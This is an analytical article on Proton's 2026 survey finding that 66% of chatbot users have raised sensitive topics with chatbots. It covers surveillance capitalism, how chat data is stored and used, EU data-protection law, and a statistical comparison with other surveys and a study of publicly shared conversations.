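# Proton's 2026 survey on what people tell AI chatbots, and its warning about surveillance

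## Proton's warning and the ideas behind it

In November 2026, Raphael Auphan, the chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy company Proton, warned that artificial intelligence is worsening the surveillance economy. He cited a Proton survey, published in September, which found that 66% of chatbot users have raised at least one sensitive topic, such as money or sexual health, with a chatbot. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *Deux utilisateurs sur trois confient leurs secrets à l'IA*, an article for the Swiss news outlet Blick, that they do so despite having very little trust in how their data is handled.

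A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. It runs on a language model, software that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and receives what users type. The surveillance economy consists of businesses that earn money by collecting personal data and using it to predict or influence people, mostly through advertising. Auphan's warning connects chatbots to this economy, and whether it is correct depends on what providers do with conversations after the chatbot has answered.

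### Proton and Auphan

Scientists who had met at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, founded Proton in 2014 to provide encrypted email. The company now also offers a VPN (a service that hides a person's internet traffic from the network carrying it), cloud storage, a password manager, video calls, shared documents and a private chatbot called Lumo. The Neuron's *The Privacy Nightmare Hiding Inside Every AI Chat* (2026), a podcast episode with the head of Proton's machine-learning team, puts its user count at more than 100 million. Many of them pay nothing, and Proton makes its money from the rest through subscriptions, so it earns more when more people decide that privacy is worth paying for. Auphan's employer sells a remedy for the problem he described, which is a good reason to check his evidence but has no bearing on whether he is right.

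Before joining Proton, Auphan ran Qwant, a French search engine, according to Proton. Qwant earns its money largely from advertising, but it says it matches advertisements to the words of a search, not to a stored profile of the person searching. Advertising does not require surveillance, so showing advertisements does not by itself make a chatbot part of the surveillance economy.

Proton does not oppose AI. Its chief technology officer wrote an internal memo on the company's own adoption of AI, which Proton published as Butler's *Proton's AI manifesto for software engineering* (2026). A few days earlier, Cox (2026) had reported in *Manifestos, Fear, and 'Loser Thinking'* that Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, was pushing engineers to build its products with AI even when they had security concerns. In public, Proton objects to how its large competitors treat the data.

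### Surveillance capitalism

Much of the thinking behind Auphan's phrase comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, who gave the fullest account of what she calls surveillance capitalism in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She begins with Google around 2000, when the search engine collected data on what people typed, how they spelled it, which results they clicked and where they were. Google's engineers used this data to improve search. Zuboff doesn't object to that use, because the users who supplied the data received its value in return.

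After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the same traces to estimate which advertisement a given person would click. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data that a company collects beyond what it needs to serve the user. In her account, this surplus is the raw material for predictions of what people will do, and the company sells the benefit of those predictions to its customers, the advertisers. Google's revenue rose from about $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and other firms copied the method.

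Zuboff also expects such businesses to move from forecasting behaviour to steering it, because a prediction is safest when the company helps to make it come true. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a mobile game whose maker charged shops and restaurants for drawing players to their doors.

Critics have mostly attacked this last step. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their clients about their powers of persuasion, and that their strength really comes from monopoly. The dispute has only limited relevance to chatbots, because thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them even if targeted persuasion works poorly.

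### Three claims in Proton's argument

Proton's case rests on three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others fail.

One idea is that people tell chatbots more than they ever told search engines. A search engine works best with a few keywords, whereas a chatbot gives better answers when it has more background, and it often prompts users for it. People revealed private matters to search engines too. In 2006 the internet company AOL released some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. *New York Times* reporters soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for numb fingers and for single men of about her age. A chatbot user might also explain why the fingers worry her, what the doctor said last time and what she is afraid of. The 66% figure alone cannot show that people tell chatbots more, because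 there is no matching figure for search. It also doesn't measure how much people reveal, so it counts someone who asked one question about a budget the same as someone who talked about a divorce every night for a year.

Proton has begun to extend its warning to AI agents that act without a prompt. Its *What is proactive AI* (2026) discusses how these agents reduce their users' privacy. People who confide in a chatbot choose what to type, but an agent with standing access to someone's email and calendar can draw on both without that person choosing what to share each time.

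Proton also claims that providers keep what they receive. In August 2026, a month before the survey, it promoted this claim with a standalone demonstration called AI Paper Trail. Pogorelec (2026) tried the demonstration on an iPhone and described, in *AI Paper Trail shows the privacy cost of talking to AI*, how it shows what ChatGPT conversations can reveal about a user's habits, interests and personal data. This is the easiest of the three claims to check, because providers publish terms stating how long they keep conversations.

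Proton's warning depends mostly on the remaining claim, that the business model rewards providers for using the data. Eamonn Maguire, who leads Proton's machine-learning team, argued in the interview with The Neuron that big technology companies' business model prevents them from building private AI. Yen's target is much the same. In his TechRadar interview, *Nine out of ten people prefer our version of the internet*, he contrasts Proton's idea of the internet with Google's.

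This is a fair starting point for describing Google or Meta, which make most of their money from advertising. It fits less neatly for a provider that makes its money from subscriptions. Such a company may still want the conversations, chiefly to train later models. In Zuboff's terms, that looks more like Google's early practice of using data from users to improve its product than like selling predictions to advertisers. The likeness is imperfect, because the improved model goes out to millions of other customers, and the person whose conversations about a marriage or illness helped train it may get little back. Still, objecting to training on chats is different from objecting to advertising, and Auphan's phrase covers both only loosely.

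His word "worsening" also implies a comparison with what came before. Advertisers could already learn a great deal from browsing histories, purchases and location records. AI may matter in another way, by making it cheap to infer personal details from anything people have written. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich took the public comments of 520 Reddit users and had language models guess personal attributes such as income, location and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The guesses did not rely on anything those people had told a chatbot. So AI could strengthen the surveillance economy even if every provider deleted its logs, and a survey of what people tell chatbots would not measure that.

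### The path of a message

Suppose a woman types this into a chatbot on her phone: "My husband moved out in June, I've missed two mortgage payments, and the clinic says I have chlamydia. What do I do first?" Four points on the message's route matter for her privacy.

She can read the text on her phone, and so can anyone who unlocks it. When she presses send, the app adds an account identifier, the time, the type of phone and its internet address. The identifier is linked to her email address and perhaps her payment card, and the internet address often reveals her region. The app encrypts all of this, along with her text, before sending it, much as a bank's website does. The café whose wifi she is using can see that she contacted the provider, but not what she wrote.

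The provider's server removes that encryption on arrival. People sometimes confuse this with end-to-end encryption, in which only the communicating parties, such as two friends on a messaging app, can read a message, and the company carrying it cannot. A chatbot provider is the recipient of the user's messages, so it can read them. The server then assembles what the model will receive: the provider's standing instructions, the earlier part of the conversation, any facts that the memory feature has saved about her, and the new message. Automatic filters commonly check the text for signs of danger or abuse. If the chatbot searches the web, a version of her question may also go to a search company.

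The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which the provider may rent from another firm. Software cuts her text into short pieces, converts them into numbers and computes a reply piece by piece. An ordinary service needs the text in readable form to do this. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are too slow for everyday chatbots, so operators who want stronger protection tend to run the model inside sealed hardware meant to keep out even their own staff. Answering her does not change the model. It retains nothing of the conversation, so the server has to supply the earlier messages again when she sends a follow-up.

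It can do so because the server stores her message, the reply and the accompanying details in a database, which also lets her reopen the conversation on a laptop the next day. Providers normally encrypt the database too, but they hold the key, so encryption protects her against someone who steals a disk but not against an employee with the right permissions or a court order. With zero-access encryption, the company cannot read the stored data because it lacks the key, but this does not by itself hide the text from the model while it generates a reply.

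Most of the later risks start with the log, because the provider can copy from it. A memory feature may save the fact that she has separated and bring it up in a conversation about holidays in March. Users seldom ask for such notes. Werdmuller (2026), in *Notable links*, quotes a press report on a study in which ChatGPT had created 96% of the saved memories without being asked. The provider may also put the conversation into a training set. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, warns in its 2024 explainer *Large language models and data protection* that models can later reproduce personal data, including text that users entered. Staff or contractors may read a sample to judge the quality of the replies, an advertising system may use the subject matter, and lawyers or police may ask for the record. If she deletes the conversation, it disappears from her screen at once, but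 the log and the copies are deleted only as far as the provider's rules and systems allow. It is also hard to remove one person's words from a model that has already been trained on them.

### What the law counts as sensitive

All three of her troubles are sensitive in the everyday sense, since she would mind a stranger knowing any of them. The law defines sensitive data differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version give extra protection to a fixed list of what lawyers call special-category data. The list covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

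Her infection is clearly on the list, but her missed mortgage payments are not, even though they could harm her more than the diagnosis if a lender or fraudster learned of them. They are still ordinary personal data, which the provider must keep secure and may use only on a proper legal basis.

It is less clear whether the list covers the separation. A broken marriage is not on it, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that the name of a person's spouse or partner can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that information revealed indirectly also counts. By that reasoning, the words "my husband" might be enough if the provider knows the user's sex. Swiss law, under which Proton operates, has a somewhat longer list that includes the private sphere and social assistance. That list would probably cover the separation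 and a claim for benefits, but not the mortgage.

A provider can sometimes use ordinary data without asking the user first by relying on its "legitimate interests", which means weighing its business reasons against the user's rights. The GDPR forbids any use of special-category data unless a specific exception applies, and for a consumer chatbot the most likely exception is explicit consent.

Real messages mix the two kinds, as hers does. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects a batch of data without being able to separate the items, the ban covers the whole batch if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. A chat log looks much like such a batch. But that case concerned data about people's visits to other websites and apps, and a chatbot user types her message on purpose, so it is uncertain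 how far the ruling applies to chat logs.

Proton's survey used the everyday sense of the word and included money on its list. The share of users who have given a chatbot special-category data could therefore be considerably lower than the survey's 66%.

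## What the Proton survey asked and found

Proton published the survey on its blog on 24 September 2026. It covered 4,014 chatbot users in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Parler à l’IA de sa vie privée* (2026), an article on the French technology site PhonAndroid. Respondents said whether they had raised sensitive topics with a chatbot, how much they trusted AI companies with private information, what worried them about the use of their conversations, and what would make them share more.

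The topics in the press coverage include money, mental health, sexual health, trouble at work, relationships and family conflict. Neither PhonAndroid nor Izaguirre's Blick article gives the complete list or the exact question. Both also leave out the polling firm, the fieldwork dates, how the firm found its respondents, and whether it weighted the answers, which means counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and sex. Journalists often omit such details, so their absence is no sign that Proton hid them. *Viele Nutzer vertrauen KI-Chatbots intime Themen an* (2026), a German news report, has "Juli" and "August" among its keywords, which is a faint clue to the fieldwork dates. The sample size is just over four times 1,000, which is what one would expect if Proton had ordered about 1,000 interviews per country from a commercial panel.

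The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US professional body for pollsters, expects its members to disclose all of these details because each can change the result. People recruited through a privacy company's newsletter would probably worry more about privacy than people recruited through a supermarket loyalty scheme. A leak of chat records in the week of the interviews could increase that worry. DuckDuckGo, another privacy company with a chatbot service, disclosed more about its own survey. According to the security news site CyberInsider, DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 American adults through an online panel called PureSpectrum between 17 and 27 June 2026, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points.

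### Whom the 66% describes

News outlets applied the survey's best-known figure, 66%, to different groups. PhonAndroid gives it for all respondents, which matches Izaguirre's "about two in three". TechRadar's *We are telling AI chatbots our biggest secrets*, published on the day of the survey, gives it for British AI users. Belfiore (2026), in *En France, 60% des utilisateurs de chatbots partagent leurs confidences* on the French site Clubic, gives 60% for French users.

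These figures can all be true. If each country supplied a quarter of the sample, and the figure was 66% overall, 66% in Britain and 60% in France, then the Germans and Americans together must have averaged about 69%, or between 67.5% and 70.5% allowing for rounding. TechRadar may also have mistaken the overall figure for a British one, in which case this calculation doesn't hold. The result would also change if Proton weighted the countries by population, because the United States has more people than the other three combined and would dominate the total. The safest reading is that 66% describes the whole sample and that the British result was the same or close to it.

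Everyone in that sample already used chatbots, which some of the coverage left out. Blick wrote in its headline that "more than one person in two" unloads their private life on an AI, and TechRadar wrote in its introduction that two-thirds of "Brits" use AI as a confidant. If half of a country's adults use chatbots, 66% of users is 33% of adults, and the headline is wrong by a wide margin. The result also depends on how Proton defined a user. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice in 2024 has had much less opportunity to mention a debt or a rash than someone who opens it every morning, so a survey of only regular users will produce a higher figure than one that includes anyone who has ever tried a chatbot.

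TechRadar's wording also overstates the behaviour, because using a chatbot as a confidant implies much more than having raised a sensitive topic with one at least once.

### Trust, worry and willingness to share

| Result | Share | Group | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have raised at least one sensitive topic | 66% | All respondents | PhonAndroid |
| Have raised at least one sensitive topic | 66% | British users | TechRadar |
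| Have raised at least one sensitive topic | 60% | French users | Belfiore |
| Have great trust in AI companies to protect private information | Under 20% | All respondents | PhonAndroid |
| Have little or no trust in them | 42% | All respondents | PhonAndroid |
| Worry that companies will use chats to profile them | 64% | British users | TechRadar |
| Would be more inclined to share if chats were not used for training | 44% | All respondents | PhonAndroid |
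| Would be more likely to use a chatbot designed around privacy | Over 70% | All respondents | PhonAndroid |

Izaguirre reports that the favourite topics differed by country, with Germans tending to bring up their mental health, Americans their careers, and the French their finances and savings. The article gives no percentages for these, so it is unclear how far each topic led the next.

The results on trust are less bleak than the coverage suggests. Izaguirre writes that fewer than one person in five trusts AI companies with sensitive data, whereas PhonAndroid reports that fewer than one in five expressed *great* trust. The difference is important because at least 38% of respondents fell between great trust and distrust, and presumably had some trust or no opinion. Distrust was more common than great trust, but fewer than half of respondents (42%) expressed little or no trust.

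Much of the coverage describes a contradiction in which people confide in companies they distrust, but the published totals don't show how many people do both. The 66% of respondents who raised a sensitive topic and the 42% who have little or no trust in AI companies add up to 108%, so at least 8% must be in both groups, and at most 42% are. If trust had no connection with confiding, the overlap would be about 28%. Among British users, at least 30% must both confide and worry about profiling, because 66% and 64% add up to 130%. The contradiction is therefore real for some people, but only a breakdown of the confiders by their level of trust would show how common it is.

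The reports differ slightly on how many people would be more inclined to share sensitive information if companies guaranteed not to train on it. Izaguirre writes that one person in two would, and PhonAndroid gives 44%. The exact figure is better to use, and it means that most respondents did not say the guarantee would make them more open. That majority could include people who already share freely, people who would never tell a chatbot anything private, and people who wouldn't believe the guarantee.

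The finding that over 70% would be more likely to use a privacy-focused chatbot is the survey's weakest guide to behaviour. As reported, the question didn't mention a price, weaker answers or the effort of moving to a new service, any of which might stop a person from switching. The result doesn't predict how many people would leave ChatGPT for a private rival, and Proton's own sales would be better evidence of that.

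### Sampling error

A random sample rarely matches the population exactly. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people give a certain answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true figure lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample's in about 95 samples out of 100. With 1,000 respondents and a result of 66%, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34/1,000), or about 0.015, which gives a margin of 2.9 percentage points and a range of about 63% to 69%. This margin applies to a single country, if each contributed about 1,000 people. For all 4,014 respondents, it is about 1.5 points. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat.

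The French and British results differ by 6 points. The margin of error for a difference between two random samples of 1,000 is about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The French may really confide less, but the translated question may also have had a slightly different meaning, or French chatbot users may differ from British ones in age or in how often they use the programs.

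Izaguirre writes that the gap between trust in humans and trust in AI as sources of advice is narrowing, and adds "38% contre 40%" in brackets. In that order, the figures would be 38% for humans and 40% for AI. But "narrowing" would be an odd word if AI were already ahead, and the same article reports that friends and family remain the preferred listeners for the most intimate subjects, with AI gaining ground mainly in financial advice and career questions. The figures may have been swapped somewhere between Proton's results and the article. Either way, they are close to a tie, because with 4,014 respondents the margin on the difference between two such shares is roughly 2 to 3 points, depending on how Proton put the question. Izaguirre also cites no earlier measurement, which would be needed to show that the gap is narrowing.

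All of these margins assume that chance alone decided who took part, which is seldom true of online polls. Their respondents have usually signed up to a panel and answer questionnaires for small rewards, and such people may well use chatbots more than others do. If, for example, 80% of heavy chatbot users and 50% of light users have raised a sensitive topic, and heavy users make up 40% of all users, the true figure is 62%. A panel in which heavy users make up 60% will show 68%, an error of 6 points, which is four times the sampling margin for the full sample. Interviewing 40,000 people from the same panel would not reduce this error, and weighting by age and sex would remove it only to the extent that age and sex account for heavy use. DuckDuckGo's margin of 2.2 points has the same limitation. It is the margin for a random sample of 1,944 people when the result is 50%, but the company drew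 its respondents from an online panel.

The margin of error also does not cover false or forgotten answers. Some people will not admit in a survey that they asked a chatbot about an infection, and others will have forgotten a question they typed 18 months ago. Both would make the 66% figure too low. Respondents who have just read a list of eight or ten topics may also tick one they only vaguely remember asking about, which could make the figure too high.

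### Counting people who raised at least one topic

Proton's headline figure combines several topics, so it can be high even if each topic is uncommon. Suppose the list has eight topics, and each has been raised by one user in eight, independently of the others. The chance that a user has raised none of them is (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34, so about 66% of users will have raised at least one, which matches Proton's figure.

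The headline figure depends heavily on how many topics the survey lists. At the same one-in-eight rate, four topics would give 41%, twelve 80%, and sixteen 88%. A pollster can therefore raise the figure by splitting "health" into physical, mental and sexual health, even if what people have told their chatbots stays the same. This works whenever a more specific prompt reminds someone of something they had forgotten, or covers something the broader label did not seem to include.

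The calculation is an illustration, and one of its two main simplifications is to treat all topics as equally common. In a survey of Germans, Ipsos (2026) found that 34% had consulted AI about finances and 30% about mental health. If those two were independent, 54% would have consulted AI about at least one of them. Proton's 66% may therefore be due more to a few common topics than to many rare ones.

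The topics aren't independent either. A man going through a divorce may ask about money, his children, his sleep and his lawyer within a week, while his brother uses the same chatbot only for recipes. Such clustering lowers the combined figure. If half of users had a 20% chance of having raised each topic and the other half a 5% chance, the average would still be one in eight, but only 58% would have raised at least one. If the same eighth of users accounted for all eight topics, the combined figure would be 12.5%, and if no one had raised more than one topic, it would be 100%. So if the same people tend to raise several topics, which seems likely, some of Proton's topics must be more common than one in eight for the total to reach 66%. The 66% doesn't show that most users discuss their mental health, or their sex lives, with a chatbot, though this arithmetic gives no reason to think that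 sensitive conversations are rare.

The share of users who raised each topic would help a good deal, but it wouldn't show how many had raised something more intimate than money or work, because the same people may have asked about both savings and depression. To find that number, Proton would have to recount the individual answers with money and work left out.

How Proton described each topic matters just as much. PhonAndroid refers to money problems, while Izaguirre writes that the French discuss their finances and savings. A question about which savings account pays the most interest fits only the second description, and few people would mind a stranger reading it. A "career" label would likewise cover both asking a chatbot to tidy up a CV and asking how to report a manager for harassment. If Proton's list used the broader labels, the 66% includes many exchanges that aren't sensitive.

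### Frequency, detail and identity

The headline figure includes anyone who has *ever* raised a topic with a chatbot. Among people who keep using chatbots, that figure can only go up, and it would keep rising for years even if they became more careful. To detect a change in habits, Proton would have to ask about a fixed period, such as the past 30 days, and repeat the question later.

The number of people who share sensitive information is also a poor guide to how many such conversations take place. Among 100 users, 66 who each asked one sensitive question in the past year would have sent 66 such messages. Ten who sent one every day would have sent 3,650, but a survey like Proton's would report that group as 10%. A thief or a company that wanted to build profiles would find far more material in the second group's messages.

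How much people reveal can vary just as widely within one conversation. PhonAndroid describes how a user who asks for help with a budget can, over several exchanges, disclose the household's income and then difficulties with a partner, without having planned to discuss either. The person described in a message may also be someone other than the user, since nurses ask about infections, novelists about affairs, and parents about a teenager's drinking. A respondent who had only asked on someone else's behalf might answer yes or no, depending on how Proton phrased the question. If the answer is yes, the conversation may expose a third person who never used the chatbot and had no say in what was shared.

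People can also raise a sensitive topic without being identifiable. Someone who types "what helps with panic attacks?" without logging in reveals almost nothing about who they are. Someone else might write, from an account in their own name, that they are the deputy head of the only school in a certain village and have panic attacks before inspections. Removing that person's name would protect them no better than it protected the AOL user Thelma Arnold. To measure how identifiable people are, researchers would need to read conversations, or at least ask respondents whether they had used an account and what details they had included.

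PhonAndroid points out that the answers about worry are evidence of what users fear, but don't establish that every chatbot provider uses conversations for advertising or training. Although 64% of British users worry about profiling, their provider may not do it, or it may do it and the other 36% may be too relaxed.

### Proton's commercial interest

The survey helps Proton sell Lumo. A high figure for confiding in chatbots makes the danger look widespread, a low figure for trust makes existing services look unfit, and the answers about privacy-focused chatbots point towards a product like Proton's. Press coverage also promoted Lumo. TechRadar's summary of the survey ends with Lumo, which it says "aims to fix this trust gap". PhonAndroid's article ends by describing Lumo's protections and linking to a 23% discount on it.

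A company can pay for an honest survey and still choose which questions to ask, which topics to list and which result to put in the headline. Proton's choices, as far as the coverage shows them, mostly push the headline figure up, but they aren't evidence that it invented answers. It surveyed only chatbot users, counted topics such as money and careers alongside sexual health, and chose a total that includes anyone who had shared even one topic. Each choice is defensible. Non-users have no chats to expose, and many people regard their finances as private. But a chatbot provider that wanted to reassure its customers could have asked the same 4,014 people whether they had shared intimate details about themselves in the past week, and truthfully published a much smaller number.

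Some results are also less convenient for Proton than the headline. Friends and family are still the first choice for the most intimate subjects, and fewer than half of respondents said a promise not to train on their chats would make them more open, although that promise is one of Lumo's selling points. Proton might have left these results out if it only wanted to alarm people.

Proton's interest as the sponsor matters most where outsiders have to take its word. Anyone can check the sampling formula and see that 66% and 42% overlap. But small choices in recruitment, wording and question order can move an answer by several points without showing in the published percentages. For example, people will probably report more worry if a questionnaire opens with a paragraph about data leaks than if it opens with a question about recipes. Agreement with DuckDuckGo's survey would offer only limited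 reassurance, since DuckDuckGo competes for the same privacy-minded customers and has similar reasons to publish a high number. A survey by an organisation with no chatbot to sell would be a better check, and records of real conversations would be better still, because they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit.

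## How the figure compares with other surveys and chat records

Pollsters asked similar questions in at least three other surveys in 2026, two of which had sponsors that don't sell chatbots. The published results range from 32% to 63%, mostly because the surveys differed in who answered and what counted as confiding.

### Surveys by Pew, Ipsos BVA and DuckDuckGo

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had the most reliable sample. It surveyed 3,488 US adults from a randomly selected panel between 22 and 28 June 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out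 what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 18% to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

Ipsos BVA interviewed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 online between 9 and 26 January 2026, with 1,000 each in France, Germany and Sweden, and 800 in Ireland. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, and Groupe VYV, a French mutual health insurer, commissioned the survey. According to *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), 48% of the French respondents use AI tools to talk about intimate and personal subjects, compared with 54% in Sweden, 62% in Ireland and 63% in Germany.

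Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) presented two French results as if they covered all the countries surveyed. Its opening reports that "nearly one in two" young people in Europe discuss such matters with chatbots, but the average for all 3,800 respondents is about 56%. It also reports that 51% of the whole sample find it easy to discuss their problems with a chatbot, but the figure was 56% or 57% in every country except France.

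DuckDuckGo, which runs a private chatbot service called Duck.ai, published its *Survey* in August 2026. In it, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 56% among people who called themselves AI enthusiasts, and the company put that number first in its headline. Among parents with children at home it was 43%, compared with 25% among other users.

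| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | What counts | Published result | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton | Proton, which sells a private chatbot | 4,014 chatbot users in four countries | Having raised at least one sensitive topic | 66% | 66% |
| DuckDuckGo | DuckDuckGo, which runs a private chatbot service | 1,944 US adults | Having told a chatbot something withheld from someone close or a professional | 32% of AI users | 32% |
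| Ipsos BVA | CNIL and Groupe VYV | 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries | Using AI to talk about intimate and personal subjects | 48% (France) to 63% (Germany) | About 55% (France) to 70% (Ireland) |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults | Using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% of adults | About 69% |

The Pew and CNIL surveys are independent of privacy vendors, but CNIL's job is to protect personal data, and Groupe VYV, an insurer, has a business interest in health.

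### Population, wording and range of topics

Both independent surveys included people who never use chatbots, so their published results look lower than Proton's. The last column of the table corrects for this. In France, 86% of the young respondents use AI tools, so the 48% who discuss personal subjects with them are about 55% of users. The correction for Pew is rougher because the share of users comes from a separate Pew report. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts that share at 49% of US adults, so Pew's 34% is about 69% of users. If use had risen to 55% of adults by late June, the result would be 62%.

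Pew's figure for health alone is therefore about as high as Proton's for its whole list of topics. This is the best evidence that Proton's 66% isn't merely the result of a sample skewed toward a high figure. But Pew's eight reasons include getting health information quickly and at little or no cost, which would cover a routine question about hay fever tablets.

People can also ask a chatbot about health without disclosing anything about their own. Kikuchi and colleagues found that, among people who use chatbots for health, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Some of that last group presumably ask only general questions.

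DuckDuckGo's result is lower because it asked whether people had told a chatbot something they had withheld from at least one person on a list. A man who discusses his debts with a chatbot and with everyone he knows counts toward Proton's 66% but not DuckDuckGo's 32%. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer and doesn't mention it to colleagues counts toward the 32%, even if they tell everyone else. At one point DuckDuckGo describes the parents' answers as things they had "never shared with another person", a much stronger claim than withholding something from one person on the list.

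Pew's closest equivalent finding is that 18% of adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. That is about 37% of chatbot users, close to DuckDuckGo's 32% even though Pew asked only about health. The similarity gives some reason to believe that roughly a third of American users discuss with a chatbot things they find hard to raise with people.

The things people tell AI but not others vary in seriousness. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Imagining the Digital Future, a centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked people whether they ever tell AI such things, and invited those who said yes to explain. One person wanted to keep a landlord from finding out about wipes flushed down a toilet. Other answers range from recipes that one respondent pretends to be good at making to suicidal thoughts that another hides from a therapist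 for fear of being sent to hospital.

The French part of the Ipsos BVA survey shows how far wording alone can move a result, because the same people answered two versions of the question. The 48% comes from a list of specific uses, four of which the pollster classed as intimate and personal: advice when stressed (35%), advice about problems with family, friends or a partner (33%), advice when sad, angry or feeling low (32%), and advice on handling conflicts (26%). A separate question asked AI users how often they talk to AI about their personal or intimate life or ask it for advice. 34% answered "never", so 66% do it at least occasionally, compared with 55% on the first measure. Differences between countries or samples can't explain this 11-point gap. The match with Proton's 66% is probably a coincidence.

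Those four uses also overlap, which confirms that people who raise one personal topic with AI tend to raise others. If the uses were independent, about 84% of young French AI users would use it in at least one of these ways. The actual share is 55%.

Narrower definitions produce much smaller numbers. CRÉDOC, a French research institute that studies living conditions, surveyed the general population about what it calls relational AI. It found that 17% of people who reported four or five complaints from a list that included insomnia, headaches and depression used it, compared with 6% of those who reported none.

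Use also varies with age. In France, the share who discuss personal subjects with AI rises from 35% at ages 11 and 12 to 61% at ages 23 to 25. Across adulthood, however, use falls with age. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. A survey of people aged 11 to 25 is therefore a poor guide to adults in general, and an adult sample with too many young people would probably overstate the total.

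### What people know about their data

DuckDuckGo also asked respondents what they knew about how companies handle chats. Of the respondents, 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, meaning they can legally compel a company to hand them over. The survey covered six facts in all, including that a provider's employees may review chats and that employers can see into work accounts. Overall, 43% knew none of the six, as did a third of self-described active AI users.

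Awareness may be lower than the survey suggests, because people who are told a fact and asked whether they knew it may say "yes" to avoid embarrassment. After learning about training on chats, 58% of respondents said they were uncomfortable with it, and 30% were very uncomfortable. These discomfort results need more caution than the awareness results, because respondents had just heard about practices that Proton's own product claims to avoid.

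In the European survey, most young people rated their own knowledge as poor. Only 32% of the French respondents said they know what happens to information they give to AI tools, compared with 37% in Sweden and 46% in both Germany and Ireland, according to CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026). Yet 60% of the French respondents considered themselves well informed about the risks of AI in general, so many seem to feel that they understand the risks without knowing what happens to their information.

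People who confide in AI seem to know more than average about how their data is handled. Among young French people who use AI for personal matters, 44% said they know what happens to their information, 12 points more than in the whole French sample. DuckDuckGo similarly found that active users were less likely to be unaware of all six facts. Neither survey tested whether people who claimed to know could describe the rules correctly, so part of the difference may be confidence rather than knowledge.

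Trust is low in DuckDuckGo's American survey, where 14% mostly or completely trust large AI companies to protect their data and 39% don't trust them at all. This is somewhat less trust than Proton's respondents reported. Young people in France were more divided when Ipsos BVA asked whether someone who talks to an AI about their personal life can trust it to make sure that nobody uses what they say. About half said they could at least partly, but only 17% said "totally".

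### Private data in publicly shared conversations

All of these results depend on what people remember and will admit. *Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 paper by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, examined what people had typed. In August 2025 the researchers collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had shared through public links, and that search engines or web archives had picked up. They analysed 100,342 of these conversations, 87% of them from ChatGPT.

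The researchers kept only the users' messages. A program replaced text in a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders. A language model running on the researchers' own machine then looked for 44 kinds of private data, including names, home addresses, medical conditions and bank details. It rated each finding for sensitivity, how directly it identified someone, and whether the user had revealed the information itself or only mentioned the subject.

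The model flagged private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. It found 9,623 separate disclosures, and the largest groups were locations (3,485) and personal details such as names and jobs (2,217). There were 447 disclosures of financial data and 327 of health data, or about one health disclosure for every 300 conversations in the collection. The researchers classed 76% of the disclosures as low-risk and 23% as high-risk or critical. The critical group includes working passwords, health records of identifiable people and data about children.

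The rate varied widely by service, with the model flagging 7% of conversations from ChatGPT, 10% from Gemini and 37% from Copilot. The collection has only 2,571 Copilot conversations and no information about who shared them or why, so the difference may be due to the kind of work people do with Copilot and the links they choose to share.

Longer conversations were more likely to contain private data. Mollaeefar and colleagues found it in 20% of the 2,036 conversations that they had to split because they were too long for the model, two and a half times the overall rate. In those conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. People may relax as they go on, but the researchers acknowledge that they could also be explaining a problem first and supplying the exact details when the chatbot needs them. A longer text also has more room for an address or a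 name, even if the writer's caution never changes.

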